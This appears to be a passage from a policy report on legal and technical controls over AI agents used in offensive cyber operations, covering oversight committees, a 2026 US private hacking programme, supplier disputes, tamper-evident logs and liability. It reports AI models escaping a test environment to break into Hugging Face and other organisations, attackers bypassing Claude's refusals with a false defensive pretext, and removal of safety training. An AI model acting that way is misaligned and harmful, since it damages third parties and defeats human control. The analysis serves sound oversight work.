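A unit that skips the real work has a one in 20 chance of being caught, so the penalty must be worth more than 20 times the effort saved. If AI agents raised the number of notices to 2,000 and the committee still examined 20, the chance would fall to one in 200. That growth is plausible, given that the US assistant secretary for cyber policy, Sutton (2026), told Congress in *CYBERCOM Posture* that it was "imperative we adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed". Malik and colleagues acknowledge that legislators tend to avoid laborious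 inspections, and they know of no direct test of their mechanism in secret oversight.

Malik and colleagues' argument has a second gap. If, as they claim, officials would face worse consequences for sustaining false testimony than for failing to notify, an official who wants to avoid a proper review should send no notice at all. They would make non-notification trigger a separate duty to report, but a government that hides an operation can ignore that duty too. They also concede that if the duty depended on an internal finding about who commanded the system, officials could avoid it by never making the finding, so they would tie it to the approval itself.

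The technical lock could close much of this gap. The gate that holds the login for the foreign server could send the committee a sealed notice as soon as the commander signs, and withhold the login until the committee's system confirms receipt. The unit could still attack without notifying the committee by bypassing the gate, and the committee's computers would become an attractive target for foreign spies.

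Questioning is also better at exposing lies than carelessness. An officer who spent thirty seconds on the request can truthfully testify that they assessed proportionality. To detect this, the committee would have to ask what evidence the officer looked at and understand the answer, so it needs its own technical staff. If it has them, closed questioning is probably the proposal's best feature, because the committee would learn very little from written confirmations alone.

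### Requiring a vote when civilian targets are possible

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, go further and propose requiring legislative authorisation, not just an executive order, before a state deploys an autonomous cyber weapon "whose parameters include civilian-class targets". They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets and actions within the limits of its deployment authorisation, without a person approving each engagement in real time.

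They also offer a score that a legislature could use. It rates a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to step in and can audit it afterwards. Override counts for 30 per cent of the total, understanding and prediction for 25 per cent each, and the other two for 10 per cent each. The pass mark rises with *p*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

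pass mark = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

*R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, set at 15. When *p* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, and it is 0.98 for a target that is certainly civilian.

Nayak and colleagues score eleven past state operations, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, between 0.19 and 0.66. They give a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system 0.91, which is high enough to pass against mixed targets but not against wholly civilian ones. A language model applied the same criteria in three runs and gave that system only 0.80 to 0.82, too low to pass either test. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights and scores as illustrative.

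Legislators shouldn't let these numbers decide a vote. No court has adopted a ratio of 15, and the total can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect marks for everything except override, where it scored 0.60, would total 0.88 and pass the 0.875 threshold, although nobody could reliably stop it. Nayak and colleagues therefore also check each part separately. Even so, a legislature that applied their standard would refuse every system they studied for use against civilian targets. The authorisation requirement would then amount to a ban, and it would be more honest to write it as one.

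The wording would also make the duty easy to avoid. The thirty-day approval doesn't mention civilians, so a government could argue that the approval's parameters don't include them, even though a hijacked hospital server would qualify as a threat to the grid. The duty should apply unless the approval excludes civilian systems and the agent is required to establish what a server does before touching it.

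A legislature cannot approve individual attacks either, because it acts too slowly. Japan's Diet took 14 weeks to pass its cyber legislation, including 39 hours and 20 minutes of deliberation. A legislature could approve a type of system on that timescale, but not a strike on a server that might attack within the hour. A single vote on a type of system could cover hundreds of attacks, as under the looser reading of Gillibrand's bill. A public vote would also reveal the state's capabilities to adversaries, and a closed committee would usually need new powers to vote instead.

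A legislature can still usefully decide in advance which systems and effects are never acceptable, when an emergency exception applies and how long an approval may last. Japan's Diet did some of this in 2025 and left the commission to approve individual operations. For the grid unit, a commission with one member always on call would be better than a parliament at approving operations, provided the law lets that member refuse.

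## Companies as attackers and as suppliers of the AI

Since August 2026, a US programme has allowed private companies to break into and disable foreign computers if federal officials approve in writing. Companies also supply most of the AI models that an attacker would use, whether the attacker is a contractor or a military unit. A supplier can therefore try to limit attacks that a government considers lawful, which led to a court case between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026.

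### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

President Trump's memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) created a programme that lets vetted US companies act against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans. The National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement hub, runs the programme under two executive directors, one each from the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security.

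The companies may carry out two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company collects information by entering a system without the owner's permission, and tries to stay undetected. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data, so this is an offensive cyber operation. The categories overlap slightly, because surveillance may include "manipulation or temporary disruption" needed for the spying, so long as the company doesn't intend to cause physical effects or make the infrastructure less usable. A company with approval only to spy could therefore briefly stop a program on the server it was spying on, and might be wrong about who depended on that program.

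To join the programme, a company must show technical skill, a record of successful cyber operations, secure premises and vetted staff. It signs a contract with one of the two departments, which reviews the company's participation at least once a year. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract. That is a large sum for a start-up with ten employees but a small one for a major defence contractor. Since the figure is a minimum, the departments could set the bond in proportion to a company's size or to the damage its tools could do.

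A participating company may also make commercial agreements with other businesses to receive information about threats, which it can use to propose operations. The company proposing a target may therefore have a client who wants that target attacked. The company has to disclose these agreements to the center, but the directors will often judge its request on evidence that the company itself gathered.

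Both directors must coordinate before either approves an operation. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum doesn't settle whether anybody else may approve such an operation. They also explain that government control matters so much to the companies because the programme relies on an exemption in US anti-hacking law for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies. No court has squarely decided whether that exemption protects a private company.

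Under the programme, a company that saw the grid server preparing an intrusion within the hour would gain no power to strike it. A company that discovers an imminent cyberattack on American critical infrastructure must immediately notify the center, but the public text contains no emergency exception like the one in PPD-20. The company could still block the traffic, since the memorandum does not restrict other lawful defence.

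### Rules due in October

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures. These must include standard templates for identifying targets, a way to avoid conflicts with other agencies' operations, and reporting requirements for the companies. No operation may go ahead unless it complies with the procedures.

Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still filling the programme's leadership posts. Payment and legal protection for the companies remained unresolved. The departments don't appear to have published the procedures since, and the public may never see the whole text because part of it must follow a classified annex. The directors must also report on the programme within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, to two White House officials,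 not to Congress.

A separate unit that the same center launched in November shows how much companies can do without hacking anyone. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) describes how the government will pass intelligence to banks, web hosts and social media companies, which can then pause a victim's payment, take down a malicious web address or ban a scammer's account under their own terms of service. Most of these actions are easy to reverse if the company has made a mistake.

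### What written approval would mean for an AI agent

The memorandum never mentions AI or agents. It tells the center to use automation to "streamline Program elements", which most naturally refers to the government's own paperwork. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, a law firm's summary of the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy, the bureau places its own agentic AI under human review and legal controls. That commitment doesn't bind a contractor working for another department.

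The programme's main safeguard is that the directors must review every "cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before the company acts. The memorandum doesn't define a package, although some coverage has described the requirement as approval for each engagement. Cooper and Chertoff think the term probably means a proposal that identifies the targets and the procedures.

Suppose a company persuades the directors that a ransomware gang runs the server probing the grid, and they approve a package that lets the company's AI agent stop the server's traffic for six hours. Once inside, the agent finds that the gang uses the server to control three more machines. If the package names one server, the agent must stop and the company must submit a new package. If it names "the gang's infrastructure", the agent may attack all three machines and any other machine it attributes to the gang.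 In both cases, the directors would have approved every operation in writing.

The number of requests would put the directors under pressure to accept wider packages. If 40 companies each submitted five packages a week, the directors would receive 200. A director who spent 50 hours a week only on reviewing them could give each one 15 minutes. Staff could read them first, but the easiest way to reduce the number of packages would be to let each one cover more targets. If the center also used AI to screen requests that the companies' AI had written, both systems might make the same mistake about who owned a server.

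A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval must stop the operation, limit the use of any information it wrongly collected and notify the center. This works when a person is typing the commands, but a company using an AI agent might discover the excess only after the agent had finished. If the company checked every 15 minutes, an agent running at the median pace of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's hardest test would process about 1.2 million tokens between checks.

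The memorandum's examples of exceeding the approval all involve hitting Americans or systems in the United States. If the approved foreign server turned out to hold a clinic's booking system, the agent would still be inside its approval. The company would have to notify the center if it came to believe that someone might die or be seriously injured, but the notification clause doesn't itself require the company to stop.

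The templates could deal with most of this by requiring the terms of the narrow approval described earlier and a maximum number of machines. They could also require the company to disclose that an AI agent will carry out the operation, since the same package carries different risks when it goes to a model rather than an experienced analyst.

Companies also have reason to want narrow, clear limits. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its parameters or human oversight would, by definition, be acting outside the government supervision on which the company's legal protection depends. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agentic AI to make such excesses more likely, leading to civil claims or loss of the bond.

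### Arguments over private attackers

The administration changed its position within months. In March 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he was "not talking about private sector, industry or companies engaged in a cyber offensive campaign" (Nextgov/FCW, *National cyber director doesn’t envision industry doing offensive hacking*, 2026). By the end of September he was defending the private-sector hacking programme and saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, 2026).

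Supporters of using companies against cybercriminals point to the amount of crime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts reported consumer losses in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion and argues that American companies' technology gives the country a critical advantage in offensive cyber operations. The accompanying memorandum adds that the country has historically underused those companies against criminal networks. In Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, the founder of a cybersecurity firm that works with the government says that cyberattacks will certainly increase, so it makes sense to expand takedowns too.

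The losses show that the problem is large, but not that breaking into servers reduces it. A better argument is that law enforcement agencies have long hired companies to help dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so the arrangement is less new than it looks. The founder saw the change as a private employee "pushing the button" in place of an officer. If that employee uses an AI agent, though, the company may have no person deciding whether to break into each server, which would make the official's written approval the last human decision.

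Jeff Gray, who leads incident response training with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called the programme "privateering for the digital age". Privateers were captains whom governments licensed to attack foreign merchant ships. He considers the strategy sound but expects attacks to increase in the short term, and criminals to later change tactics and hide better.

Critics worry most that an attack will hit the wrong target. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's intelligence work on cybercrime and ransomware for almost four years, told Infosecurity Magazine that very few organisations can repeatedly attribute criminal operations correctly, and that some government agencies can't either. An AI agent wouldn't remove this difficulty, and it could act on a wrong attribution sooner.

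The memorandum assumes that a foreign criminal group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" connects them. Even a group with some government direction qualifies as a target, provided the government doesn't wholly operate it. DiMolfetta's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) explains that the line between criminal hackers and the state is hard to draw in Russia. The less US officials know about a group's backers, the more easily they can approve an attack on it. The backers, however, may know whose server went down, and they would know to blame the US government, because the companies act on its behalf.

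The law firm Steptoe warns that poorly calibrated operations could escalate campaigns that hostile states run with criminals, and that participating companies could become targets. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, an opinion piece, notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources for defence 16 days after the memorandum. That is very little time to draft a national law in response, so the timing is poor evidence of an arms race. The legal objection is stronger. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) stresses that many of these intrusions remain unlawful around the world, and a US official's approval doesn't change foreign law.

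CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concludes that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the effort succeeds. For AI agents, the missing detail is how much a package can cover. If the template asks for named machines, American contractors will work under a stricter written rule than any the military's cyber commands have published.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

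A contractor or military unit may have every approval it needs and still depend on a model whose maker objects to the use. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million, and the company's usage restrictions applied to the work. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days.

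Anthropic accepted most military uses of its model Claude, but would not let the Department of Defense use it for mass surveillance of people in the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons. In late February Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop both restrictions, and Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might use for spying or sabotage.

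The government argued that elected officials and the law, not a vendor, decide what the military may do. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, and that existing law and policy already dealt with both. They argued that a commander can't negotiate with a company during an operation. They also feared that a supplier with strong views might alter or disable its model during a war.

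Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. He also thought the government contradicted itself by threatening both to label the company a security risk and to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

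The government's argument about democratic authority is strong, because nobody elected Anthropic. But "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and no published US law requires a person to approve each AI attack. Congress could answer both sides by writing the limits itself, and the dispute prompted some of the 2026 bills described earlier.

Anthropic's exceptions would not have restrained the grid agent, because they concerned weapons and domestic surveillance. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei listed cyber operations among the ways the government already used Claude. Even if the company had won everything it asked for, the department could still have let an agent disable a foreign server without approval.

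Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and that one of the designations was probably unlawful. She also said that the department was free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over how it obtains AI during a military conflict.

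As of that date, the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep using Claude. Both rulings were interim, and later decisions may have changed this. Neither ruling decided whether the two exceptions were wise, and neither gave a supplier the power to impose its terms on a government that prefers to buy elsewhere.

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the order against Anthropic and published extracts from it the next day. The company claimed red lines much like Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract expresses them differently.

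OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department permits the department to use the AI for all lawful purposes. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and from making other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. The extracts cite the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI says will continue to apply to its systems if the department later loosens the policy. In early March the two sides added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

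Tying the clause to the 2023 directive protects against a later, weaker version, but it also keeps the gaps in the 2023 text, including the cyber exclusion. For the grid agent, the clause therefore refers to a human approval requirement that no published rule contains. OpenAI's limit depends on the department's policy, whereas Anthropic wanted its limit to apply whatever that policy was.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It agreed to provide the model only through the cloud, to keep running its own safety software and to involve staff with security clearances. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Cloud delivery makes it hard to run the model on a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does little to restrain an agent that attacks a foreign server, because that agent can run in a data centre.

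### What a supplier can enforce

A usage policy is the easiest control for a supplier to write. Anthropic's general policy prohibits malicious cyber operations, and the company kept that prohibition when it made exceptions for some government customers in 2024. It is unclear whether an operation that a government considers lawful would count as malicious. A policy also does not prevent violations by itself, so a supplier needs a way to detect them.

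Vetted access restricts who gets the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, asks security professionals to verify their identity before they can use its models for riskier work. Two months later, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software, and withheld the model from general release. Such schemes keep out anonymous criminals but are less useful against a vetted customer who goes too far, or a thief who has taken over that customer's account. As publicly described, they check who is asking but don't require proof that anyone has approved a particular attack.

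Suppliers can also train a model to refuse. A refusal stops the command before it runs, but the model usually has only the user's word about the circumstances. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's refusals by claiming to run a defensive test. A strict model will also refuse a commander who has approval. Military customers therefore ask for models that refuse less, and in 2025 Anthropic released versions for national security agencies that were more willing to handle classified material.

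Monitoring lets a supplier detect attacks that its model's refusals did not prevent. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers were using Claude on computers that Anthropic could observe. It spent about ten days establishing the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The investigation let the company warn the victims, but in ten days an agent could complete about 15 attacks, one after another, if each took 15.4 hours.

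The supplier's last resort is to withdraw the service, which stops the customer from using the model for anything, including defence. If a supplier cut off the grid unit because of one improper strike, the unit would also lose the agent that blocks hostile traffic, and the people who depend on the grid would bear the risk. A supplier will hesitate to do this in a crisis, and a government has good reason to fear it. If the supplier could switch off only the offensive tools, its threat would be safer to carry out and more believable.

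#### Where these controls stop working

A supplier may see nothing of how its AI is used on classified networks. When the government suggested that Anthropic could sabotage Claude during a war, an Anthropic executive told the California court that the company had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff couldn't log in to the department's systems to change or disable the model. This was a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic couldn't have detected or stopped an unapproved attack that used Claude on those systems. OpenAI's cleared staff might do better, but only if the department lets them see the relevant work, and current targets are among a cyber unit's most closely guarded secrets.

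A customer that runs the model on its own computers can switch off any monitoring software and keep using the model after the contract ends, so the supplier's remaining protection is a lawsuit. The customer can also retrain the model because it holds the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and retraining may remove the model's refusals.

Anyone can do the same with an openly released model. In 2023 Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer has no user account to close and often doesn't know who is using the model. Before release, it can test a model's ability to attack and decide what to release, but it can't recall copies afterwards.

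Even when a supplier's controls work, customers can weaken them by switching to another supplier. The Department of Defense had a replacement agreement on the same day that it broke with Anthropic. If five suppliers can do the job and four insist on human authorisation, a customer who dislikes the condition can use the fifth. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department couldn't change models immediately, so a supplier's refusal can cause delay. But refusal can't produce a lasting rule unless the law applies the same condition to all suppliers.

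A supplier that runs the model itself could refuse to provide offensive tools until it receives a signed approval of the kind that the gate checks. It would verify that an authorised official had signed and that the approval hadn't expired. The government would still choose the target, so the supplier wouldn't become a judge of military policy. To protect secrecy, the gate could send the supplier a coded receipt with the target's address removed. No supplier seems to offer this. The condition wouldn't bind a customer that has its own copy of the model, but otherwise a commander who wanted to skip the approval would have to get around the supplier as well as the unit's own lock.

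## Records of who approved what, and penalties for attacks nobody approved

Suppose the grid agent disables the foreign server at 02:20. The approval expires at 08:00, but the server is still down at 09:40, and a clinic that depends on it can't see its appointments. The clinic's government complains. An investigator has to find out whether anyone approved the attack, what that person knew, and whether the agent stayed within the approval before a court or commander can fairly punish anyone.

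### What an investigator needs

The investigator needs the agent's full request, the evidence the officer saw, the officer's identity and authority, the time of each step, and every command the agent ran. The record should also show any departure from the approval, including attempts that the gate blocked.

A unit could easily fail to keep a record of what the officer saw. If the system stores the agent's data but not what the officer's screen showed, nobody can tell later whether the officer ignored a sign of the clinic or never saw it. The officer is to blame for ignoring the sign, but not if the request left it out.

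Kang and colleagues would also record which version of the model, prompt and policy produced each command, since a supplier's update can change how an agent behaves. Their review then compares each organisation's role, authority, duties and evidence. In their scenario of an agent that mistook a file transfer for ransomware, the review assigns part of the fault to the organisation that ran the agent, the agent's supplier and the company that delivers the logs.

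Their default test accepts a record if 95 per cent of the required items are available. That is too lenient for an attack, because a record with 19 of 20 required items would pass even if the missing item was the approval.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) proposes recording how much the human specified before launch. It distinguishes five levels, shown here with examples for the grid unit.

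| Level | What the human specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | "Run these six commands on this server at 02:20" |
| 2 | Target and type of method | "Use our login to shut down this server's traffic program" |
| 3 | Target only | "Stop this server from sending traffic" |
| 4 | A group of possible targets | "Stop the intruders' servers at this hosting company" |
| 5 | A goal only | "Keep the grid safe" |

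An investigator can quickly see from the level how much the agent decided for itself. The level doesn't cover the time limit or stopping conditions, so it can't replace the approval. An operator could also disguise a level 5 goal as a chain of narrower instructions, so whoever assigns the level has to examine the whole chain.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good modern hash, nobody has a practical way to write another text with the same fingerprint. Real fingerprints often have 64 characters, but the invented ones below have four.

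| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:05: agent asks to stop the server's traffic | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:12: commander approves this until 08:00 | 7c1e | b390 |
| 3 | 09:40: scanner finds the server still down | b390 | 42fa |

The software calculates each fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint together:

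fingerprint of entry 2 = hash(contents of entry 2 + fingerprint of entry 1)

Suppose an officer later changes "08:00" to "10:00" in entry 2, so that the outage seems to fall within the approval. When the investigator recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2, she gets d85f, but entry 3 still contains b390. The mismatch shows that somebody tampered with the log.

A more careful forger would also put d85f into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's fingerprint, which would change from 42fa to, say, 19c6. The three entries would then match each other. To catch this, the unit has to send each new fingerprint to somebody outside it, such as the commission that approves its operations. If the commission received 42fa at 09:40, a log that now ends in 19c6 is a forgery. The commission's copy would also show if somebody had deleted the last entry.

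The commission can hold the fingerprint without seeing the target. However, someone could guess the contents of a short, predictable entry and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the software should add a random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. The unit also needs a backup, because nobody can restore the original text from a fingerprint.

Kang and colleagues recommend storing the log where the agent can't rewrite it and, for high-impact systems, using a one-way channel that only carries data into the store. This protects old entries, but an agent that writes its own entries could still send false ones, so the gate and the scanner should write the log instead.

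#### Operations that nobody entered

If an officer runs attack software from a laptop that bypasses the gate, the log gets no entry, and all the fingerprints still match. Matching fingerprints can prove that nobody altered the log's entries, but not that every attack was logged. Saito and colleagues raise the same problem for civilian hackers, who can run an agent on their own computers without any company keeping a record.

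An investigator therefore has to compare the log with records that the unit doesn't control, such as a network provider's connection data, bills for rented servers and the AI supplier's usage records. If the connection data show break-ins at 14 foreign servers and the log holds approvals for only 13, somebody has to explain why the other break-in has no recorded approval.

Victims can't be relied on to report an operation that is missing from the records. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own test transcripts, and it found that its models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic already had the evidence but found it only when it reviewed the transcripts, so a unit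 also needs somebody whose job is to read the log.

### Officers and commanders

Military discipline is the most direct penalty. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can punish a member of the US armed forces for violating a lawful general order or neglecting a duty. A commander who skipped a required approval could face charges even if the attack harmed nobody. But such charges depend on an existing requirement, and the United States has published no rule that a person must approve each AI-driven cyber attack.

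More serious crimes usually require intent, which is hard to prove when the agent chose the action. Suppose the commander approved attacks on "any system that threatens the grid" and the agent chose the clinic's server. The commander didn't intend to harm a clinic, and the agent can't be guilty of anything. Nayak and colleagues note that the law professor Rebecca Crootof made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2016 and concluded that the state has to bear responsibility because no individual has the necessary intent.

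Command responsibility doesn't fully cover attacks that nobody approved. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes. This liability depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and software can't commit one.

Neglect of duty is easier to prove because it concerns what the officer did before the attack. A prosecutor could show that the officer approved the request after three seconds, or gave the agent a login that should have stayed behind the gate. A state could go further and make it an offence to run an agent that can attack without a valid approval, even if it never does. The prosecutor would then not have to prove what anyone expected the agent to do.

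#### Civilians who launch an AI agent

Saito and colleagues examine a related gap in the law of armed conflict. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it.

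A volunteer who uses a language model to write an attack script and then runs it meets this test, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. But suppose a volunteer tells a group of agents to find and exploit flaws in a military supplier's network, then leaves them to choose the machines, methods and timing over the next hours or days. Saito and colleagues argue that the harm is then many steps away from the volunteer's act, and that no other human takes part in the operation. The guidance would treat the volunteer like someone who designs or makes weapons, who participates only indirectly.

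Saito and colleagues rightly consider this result contrary to the rule's purpose, but their reading of "one step" is more open to dispute. Under the guidance, someone who lays a mine already counts as a direct participant, although the mine may explode weeks later. They answer that whoever lays a mine has already fixed how it will act, while an agent makes new decisions after launch. A court might still think that choosing an enemy network and launching an attack on it is direct enough.

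The dispute is about whether the enemy may target the volunteer. Its outcome doesn't affect whether a court may punish the volunteer, because ordinary criminal law applies to civilians in either case.

### Blame for a decision the system shaped

When an attack goes wrong, the officer who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to blame, even if the AI agent selected the evidence and the unit allowed only thirty seconds to read it. Saito and colleagues expect human approval of each action to become a weaker safeguard as AI systems get better at producing and framing the options. If so, officers will increasingly be held responsible for decisions they had little chance to change.

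Kang and colleagues offer a way to measure this. They score how much responsibility falls on the organisation that runs the agent:

score = *a* × (1 if the action was outside the permitted domain) + *b* × (1 − *P*) + *c* × (1 if the organisation broke its safeguards)

*P* is the chance that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time, and regulators choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose all three weights are 1, the action was within the domain and the organisation kept its safeguards. The organisation then scores 0.1 if *P* was 0.9 and 0.8 if *P* was 0.2, so it bears more responsibility when an officer could have done less. The score organises the evidence and doesn't calculate damages, and Kang and colleagues designed it for defensive agents.

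For an attack that needs prior approval, *P* could be the chance that a careful officer would have spotted the problem in the request. Planting defective requests as tests gives an estimate of that chance. If the whole shift misses 80 per cent of the planted defects, punishing the one officer who missed a real defect won't prevent the next mistake, and the inquiry should examine whoever set the workload and designed the screen. If the other officers catch 80 per cent and this one approved in three seconds, the officer deserves most of the blame. The investigator can tell these cases apart only if the log records what the screen showed and how long the review took.

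### Companies

A company in the August 2026 hacking programme that goes beyond its approved package can lose its contract and its bond. Breach of contract doesn't normally depend on intent, so the government only has to prove that the agent acted outside the package, which it could do with a good log.

The bond alone may not deter much. If a company expects one breach in ten to be discovered, a $1 million bond costs it an average of $100,000 per breach. A company that could earn $200,000 by attacking extra machines would still profit on average. Losing all future work is a bigger threat for a firm that depends on the programme.

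#### Criminal charges

A company that exceeds its approval may also lose the exemption that protects it from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If an AI agent moved to three more machines while the staff slept, perhaps nobody at the company knew those facts.

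The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this is to overcome. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring charges under the act as it stands, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

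Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI, told Johnson that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim not to know what its agents may do. This is a good argument that the company was careless, but it is weaker as proof of knowledge, because a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular agent was entering a particular server.

Mondaq suggests using a provision of the act that covers recklessness, for example against a company that disables an agent's safeguards and leaves it connected to the internet. However, recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. The prosecutor would still have to show that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

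Nobody had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents by 13 October 2026 (Mills, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators". The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes (Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, 2026). A government contractor wouldn't fit that description. The Justice Department also helps to run the hacking programme, so it would be deciding whether to prosecute a company for an operation one of its own officials had partly approved.

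#### Civil suits

Scholars interviewed for The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* think civil suits are more promising because the burden of proof is lower. They disagree about whether a company should pay only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or pay for the harm its agent causes however careful it was (strict liability).

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. Leaving the cage unlocked is negligent, but courts in many countries hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked. That stricter rule suits a contractor that deliberately runs an agent built to break into computers.

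Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that a legal nonprofit filed against OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The nonprofit relies on a state rule, in force since January, that a company which developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

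The Californian rule would also help the foreign clinic, if it could sue a contractor there. But plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and the nonprofit has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access. A victim also has to be willing to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted companies held accountable for such mistakes, but said in July that his company wasn't taking legal action for the time being.

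### States

A state can't avoid responsibility by showing that nobody approved the attack. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely use as a guide, the conduct of a state's organ is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues explain that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine in a military cyber unit carried out the act. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If the attack on the clinic broke international law, the grid unit's state would owe reparation even if the agent had ignored a direct order.

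The law is less clear for companies. A victim generally has to show that the state directed or controlled the operation, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, equipping and even choosing targets for a rebel force was not enough. The written package would be good evidence that the state directed an approved attack, but not that it directed what the agent did outside the package. The victim would have a stronger case if a court found that the company was exercising governmental authority, because Article 7 would then apply to the company as well.

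#### The proposal of October 2026

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by proving both that the system had a passing score on their measure of human control when the state deployed it and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

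Putting the burden of proof on the state is the proposal's best feature, because the state, unlike the clinic, has access to the unit's log. A state that kept no log would struggle to prove what its agent's limits were, so the missing records would count against it.

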